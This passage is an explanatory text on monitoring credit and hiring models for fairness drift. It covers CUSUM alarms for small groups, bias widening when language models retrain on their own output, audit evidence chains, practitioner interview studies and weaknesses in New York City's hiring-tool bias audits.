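Making loans partly to collect data also raises an ethical problem, because borrowers who default are left with a debt and a damaged credit record. But without that data, the lender already harms some people by refusing them loans they would have repaid. Small loans, no penalty charges and a clear explanation of the terms would reduce the harm to borrowers. The decision is often easier in medicine, because a hospital can collect data by offering a random share of "low-risk" patients an extra test, which doesn't leave them in debt.

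### What to track

A lender could track the following for each group, including intersectional groups, and compare the results with a fixed baseline from when it launched the model. Comparing each month only with the previous one can miss a slow decline.

| Measure | When it is available | Possible cause of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Number and share of applicants | At once | New marketing, or a broken online form |
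| Missing values in each field | At once | A supplier dropped a field, or staff stopped asking |
| Approval rate and impact ratio | At once | Different applicants, a new model or a new cut-off |
| Default rate in the training data | At each retraining | Selection by past decisions, or a new definition of default |
| Precision, and recall where exploration allows it | After the loans have run for a year or two | The model no longer fits the group |

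A lender can calculate precision from approved loans alone. Recall also depends on how many of the refused applicants were good borrowers, so it will look perfect if the lender counts only approved loans. A credit bureau can sometimes show whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, although those who got credit elsewhere are not a random sample of everyone refused. As the hospital software showed, at least one check should use a measure other than the label.

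### Alarms for small groups

A common rule in quality control raises an alarm when a rate moves more than three standard errors from its baseline. The limits come from the earlier confidence-interval formula, with the baseline as *p* and 3 in place of 1.96. Suppose 4% of applicants normally have no recorded income. The upper limit is then 5.3% for a group with 2,000 applicants a month and 12.3% for a group with 50. If the true rate doubles to 8% in both groups, the large group's alarm will almost certainly go off in the first month, while the small group's has about a one in ten chance of going off each month.

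Lowering the limit would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. A team that tracks 20 measures for 10 groups makes 200 comparisons a month. It should expect a false alarm about every two months with limits at three standard errors, but ten a month with 95% limits.

For small groups, it is better to add up evidence over time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The group of 50 normally has two blanks a month, and would have four if the rate doubled. The team can keep a running total, adding each month's blanks minus three and resetting to zero whenever the total goes negative. Normally the total stays near zero. After a doubling it rises by about one a month, so an alarm set at five would usually go off after about five months, roughly half the time the other rule would take. The team should simulate the chart on old data to see how often chance alone triggers the alarm.

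Some groups will be too small for a statistical test to detect an error. A team can then read every refusal in the group, or review a sample by hand, because even five applications with the same error are informative.

### Finding the change behind an alarm

If the team has kept versions of its data and code, it can rerun them in different combinations to find what caused a change. Suppose the share of older applicants with no recorded income rises in June. The team runs June's code on May's raw data. If the share rises there too, a change in the code caused it. If not, the team runs May's code on June's data to check whether the source changed. To search 64 daily versions for the day the fault began, the team can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain that day, and repeat. This takes six tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

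The right response depends on what changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) assesses which type of shift the evidence supports instead of prescribing retraining. If recorded defaults rise among older borrowers because they are struggling, retraining may help. If they rise because a supplier now counts a loan as defaulted after 30 days instead of 90, retraining will build the error into the model.

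Replacing a model takes time, even when the replacement is justified. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* points out that strict quality checks at financial institutions delay the release of a new model after they detect a problem. A lender should decide in advance what to do during the delay, such as restoring an earlier version or having a person review the affected group's refused applications.

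### Retraining on generated data

Language models can affect their own future training data too, because people publish model-generated text and developers collect it. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether this feedback widens disparities. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the cycle five times.

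Each round of training either continued from the previous model ("recursive") or started afresh but used text from the previous model ("iterative"). The model wrote each biography either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one ("seeded") or after seeing three real examples ("few-shot").

The researchers measured bias by asking the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap score below summarises differences in recall between men and women, and lower is better. It was 13.18 after training on human text alone. The general knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and started at 42.1%.

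| Training | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | General knowledge after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Recursive, few-shot | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Iterative, seeded | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Iterative, few-shot | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

In all four cases, the gap widened in the first round, when general knowledge had barely fallen. In three, it ended well above its starting point. In the fourth, it returned almost to where it began, but this can hardly be counted as a fairness success, because by then the model scored no better on general knowledge than random guessing among four answers, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

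Meanwhile, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the recursive seeded run, but the researchers calculated it on each round's training data, which was increasingly the model's own predictable writing. As with the lender that labels its own rejects, the model scored better because the test had become easier. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the gap varied between rounds, so the size of the effect could be quite different in large commercial models.

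Synthetic tabular data can also serve some groups worse than others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, attribute this to patterns too complex for the generator, sampling error in small groups, and noise added for privacy. For example, an error of 10 people in a count is 1% of a group of 1,000 but 20% of a group of 50.

A team needs a record of which data is synthetic to control how much generated data it uses, though the record doesn't make a model fairer by itself. Proskurina and colleagues cite studies in which keeping enough human data slowed or prevented the general decline in quality. Their own experiments did not test whether keeping enough human data also stops the gender gap from widening, or whether labelling synthetic text helps.

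A lender can take the same precaution by adding a field that records whether each outcome was observed in normal lending, observed through exploration, inferred or generated. The lender can then exclude inferred and generated outcomes from its test data and from the default rates it monitors, and retrain the model without them to see whether they caused a disparity.

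## Preparing the evidence for an audit

After a year in use, a model may have datasheets, lineage graphs, repair tests and monthly charts. A reviewer, such as an internal auditor, a customer or a regulator, can use these records only if they are linked to each other. The reviewer should be able to trace any claim, such as "the training data are representative of applicants", to the exact version of the data, the test, the result, what the company decided and who was responsible.

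### Following one claim

The retail chain in the earlier sample record trained a model on 8,200 online applications for store-manager jobs and left out about 900 paper applications. The table traces one claim about that data, using invented figures.

| Link | Entry | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | People over 50 make up about the same share of the training data as of everyone who applied in 2025 | Ask whether the 2025 applicants are the right comparison |
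| Data | Version 3: 8,200 records, with a checksum (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) | Recalculate the checksum and count the records |
| Test | Share over 50 in the data divided by their share of applicants; lower limit of 0.8, set on 2 March | Check that the limit is older than the result |
| Result | 738/8,200 = 9%, against 15% of applicants, so the ratio is 0.60; failed on 9 March | Rerun the script |
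| Decision | Add the 900 paper applications, which managers had rated at the time. Rejected option: giving older online applicants more weight, because they may differ from people who apply on paper | Look for a sample of the paper applications in version 4 |
| Person | The head of recruitment, who signed on 16 March and overruled an earlier refusal on grounds of cost | Ask her why |

Half of the people who applied on paper were over 50, so version 4 has 1,188 people over 50 among 9,100 records, or 13%. The ratio is now 0.87, and the claim passes. The failed result should stay on file as good evidence that the test can fail.

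The reviewer should choose which claim to check, since a company can always prepare its best one. It also helps to start outside the data, for example by taking a paper application from a store's filing cabinet and looking for it in version 4. A reviewer who samples only from the file will never find the people missing from it. One person interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues analyses vehicle crash data. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team could have perfectly ordered records of 10,000 crashes and still lack the tenth of crashes that, by his estimate, includes 95% of fatal accidents.

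A complete chain of evidence for one claim doesn't support any other. The claim that the managers' ratings measure suitability needs its own chain, and a reviewer who followed it would find the instruction to rate how well people "fit your team".

### What practitioners can show today

Few companies seem able to produce such a chain. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed fourteen practitioners in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four did legal and compliance work in the audit industry. The researchers asked them how their teams would realistically handle three situations: a deployed model that does worse for one group, a promising dataset of unclear origin, and a regulator who wants proof that the training data meet the rules.

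They organised the interviews around nine dimensions of data quality, which they had matched to provisions of the GDPR and the AI Act.

| Dimension | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Art. 5(1)(d), 16 | Art. 10(3) |
| Traceability | Art. 32 | Art. 12(3), 19 |
| Relevance | Art. 5(1)(c) | Art. 10(2)(e), 10(3) |
| Timeliness | Art. 5(1)(d) | None listed |
| Completeness | Art. 5(1)(c) | Art. 10(3) |
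| Documentation | Art. 5(2), 30, 35 | Art. 11, 12, 13, 18; Annexes IV and XI |
| Accessibility | Art. 15, 20 | None listed |
| Security | Art. 5(1)(f), 25, 32 | Art. 2(7) and recitals |
| Freedom from bias | Art. 22(4) | Art. 10(2)(f) and (g), 10(3), 10(5) |

The map is a useful index, but it needs two corrections. Article 4a has since replaced Article 10(5). The traceability entry cites Article 12(3), which specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems. A lender or employer tracing its training data should look instead at Article 10(2)(b) and (c), which cover the data's origin and preparation.

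Lawyers and engineers can also mean different things by the same word. For lawyers, accuracy means that each person's record is correct, while engineers look at statistical patterns in the processed data. If a lender swaps two customers' salaries, the average stays the same, so a check on the average passes even though both records are wrong.

When asked about the regulator's visit, participants said they could provide accuracy checks, basic lineage and some examples of bias tests, but many admitted they would struggle to connect this evidence from collection to deployment. One joked that to reconstruct a dataset's history they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". Records of the same data in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis conflicted. Fairness tests mostly ran on improvised scripts, and few fairness fixes had clear criteria for success.

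Responsibility was often just as unclear. In one organisation, the data team thought the lawyers were reviewing certain procedures, while the lawyers thought the data team was handling them. Both sides wanted lawyers involved earlier. Teams did much of the work only when an audit or a failure forced them to, and one engineer's team drew lineage diagrams only "when something goes wrong".

Commercial pressure also affected decisions. Some participants said they would block a dataset of unclear origin, but one said they might experiment with it first "just to see if it helps". These are self-reports from a small number of people, mostly at large companies, and the researchers did not inspect anyone's files. People who agree to discuss compliance may also be more careful than average.

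The same researcher led a survey that reached more people. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, recruited mainly in November 2024 through professional contacts and online groups.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | 66% |
| Check data for accuracy and reliability | 50% |
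| Act on data quality because it affects model performance | 68% |
| Have problems with missing critical values | 43% |
| Have problems with lack of documentation | 41% |
| Have problems with biased data | 30% |

Filling in missing values, the most common activity, worsened fairness in many of Guha and colleagues' tests, so a log entry for it is not evidence of less bias.

Respondents who worked with legal teams knew of 3.8 aspects of personal data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. Working with lawyers may not explain the whole difference, because respondents in regulated fields and large companies also tended to be more involved in data protection. Still, the survey's recommendation to give each project a named legal contact takes little effort to follow. Wang and colleagues also recommend naming an owner for each quality dimension, having the pipeline save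 evidence as it runs, and blocking a release when a check fails. Such a block would have kept the retail chain from releasing a model trained on version 3.

Assigning an owner to each part of the pipeline may not be enough. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and other safety-critical work, from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Teams owned particular sources, models or checks, but nobody owned the chain between them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Some checks were also circular. One engineer couldn't have people inspect every label, so he used a model trained on the same kind of labels to flag suspicious ones. It found many errors, but such a model can miss errors that are common in its own training data. A reviewer given an automated label check as evidence should ask what data the checking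 model was trained on.

Companies that buy AI systems have even less information to rely on. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen people in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in core business processes. Ten said they had to trust blindly that suppliers complied with the rules, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and six reported a lack of systematic bias testing. Two said that auditors face financial pressure to sign off.

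### What New York's hiring audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and gives outsiders a chance to examine published evidence. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

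That figure does not prove that the other 98% broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a problem that gave *Null Compliance* (2024) its title. That earlier study found 13 different audit reports and concluded that the law was of limited benefit to ordinary job seekers.

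At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits. But many of the published ratios are unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

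s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of 20 other applicants is unknown. If all 20 are women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 37.5% (45/120, if none of the 20 were selected) to 54% (65/120, if all were), and the ratio anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08. In the audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

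The required measure also poorly matches how employers use scores. For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group above the median score, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the top 200 candidates are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

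An employer can also publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to contain the same results.

The rules are partly to blame. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, judged that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors interviewed for that study had trouble getting the data they needed. Some auditors go beyond the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria that cover a company's governance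 and risk assessment as well as its impact ratios.

Enforcement has been weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's oversight of its own systems is similarly weak because it relies on agencies to declare which AI tools they use, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports.

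### Signs of a file written for show

The New York audits and the interviews suggest several warning signs. Each is a good reason to ask for the underlying records, though none proves bad faith.

- The test could not have found a problem. Some New York audits used randomly generated scores, and one set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.
- Nothing ever fails. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.
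- The arithmetic doesn't work. Some published selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.
- Nobody can tell what the company tested. The date when the employer first used the tool was missing from 86% of the audits, and the job from 62%.
- Old results disappear. Some employers or auditors put the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.
- The conclusion is much broader than the test. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.
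- Every document dates from the weeks before the review, and the people who signed them can't explain the decisions.

A short file with a failed test, a dated decision and an admitted gap is usually more credible than a long one without any.

### Do better records reduce bias?

None of these interview, survey and audit studies measured whether documentation or lineage made a model's decisions fairer. Gopinath and colleagues leave the effect on outcomes to future work. Direct evidence from working systems seems scarce, so the case for keeping records rests mainly on individual examples and reasoning.

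Comparing companies that keep good records with those that don't would not settle whether good records help. In Wang and colleagues' survey, respondents who took steps to represent groups fairly were more likely to report biased data as a problem (a correlation of 0.58). The researchers think that teams take such steps where bias is already visible or severe. Companies with good records could likewise appear more biased because they find more of their bias. A better study would give lineage tools to a random half of a company's teams, then compare how soon each half found errors, including some planted for the study, and how large the disparities were in their finished models.

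Some researchers have studied an earlier step, whether people notice problems at all. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied how engineers notice, analyse and act on ethical concerns while preparing training data, and observed that nobody yet knew how they would use the available remedies. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues built a tool that traces data through a data scientist's code and, during the work, shows warnings about proxies, missing data and gaps between groups. This seems a more promising use of lineage than an archive that people open only for an audit, because changing a filter takes much less work before the model is finished.

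Outsiders have also used records to find specific faults, as when Dodge and colleagues reran C4's word filter from its developers' description. But the filter had already harmed the dataset by then, and writing the description had not led the developers to run that test themselves.

Critics can argue that paperwork takes time away from improving the data. One bank data scientist told Wang and Groth that he spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, time he could have spent rechecking labels. Paperwork can also create false confidence. According to one compliance specialist, once lawyers had approved a design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of documentation for voice datasets, acknowledges that documentation isn't enough to counter bias unless it prompts someone to act, for example by collecting more diverse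 data.

Nobody can check an undocumented claim. Eleven of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained of too much reliance on good faith and assumptions. The New York audits were often poor, but researchers found the random scores and the faulty arithmetic only because employers had to publish something.

The reply is convincing for records that let someone repeat a test or question a decision, but it does little to justify 200 pages of prose. The retail chain's evidence for its claim about older applicants fits in six rows, and software could fill in the version, checksum and result. A team with limited time could write similar rows for its most important claims first, and cut any other document that isn't needed for a test, decision or legal duty.
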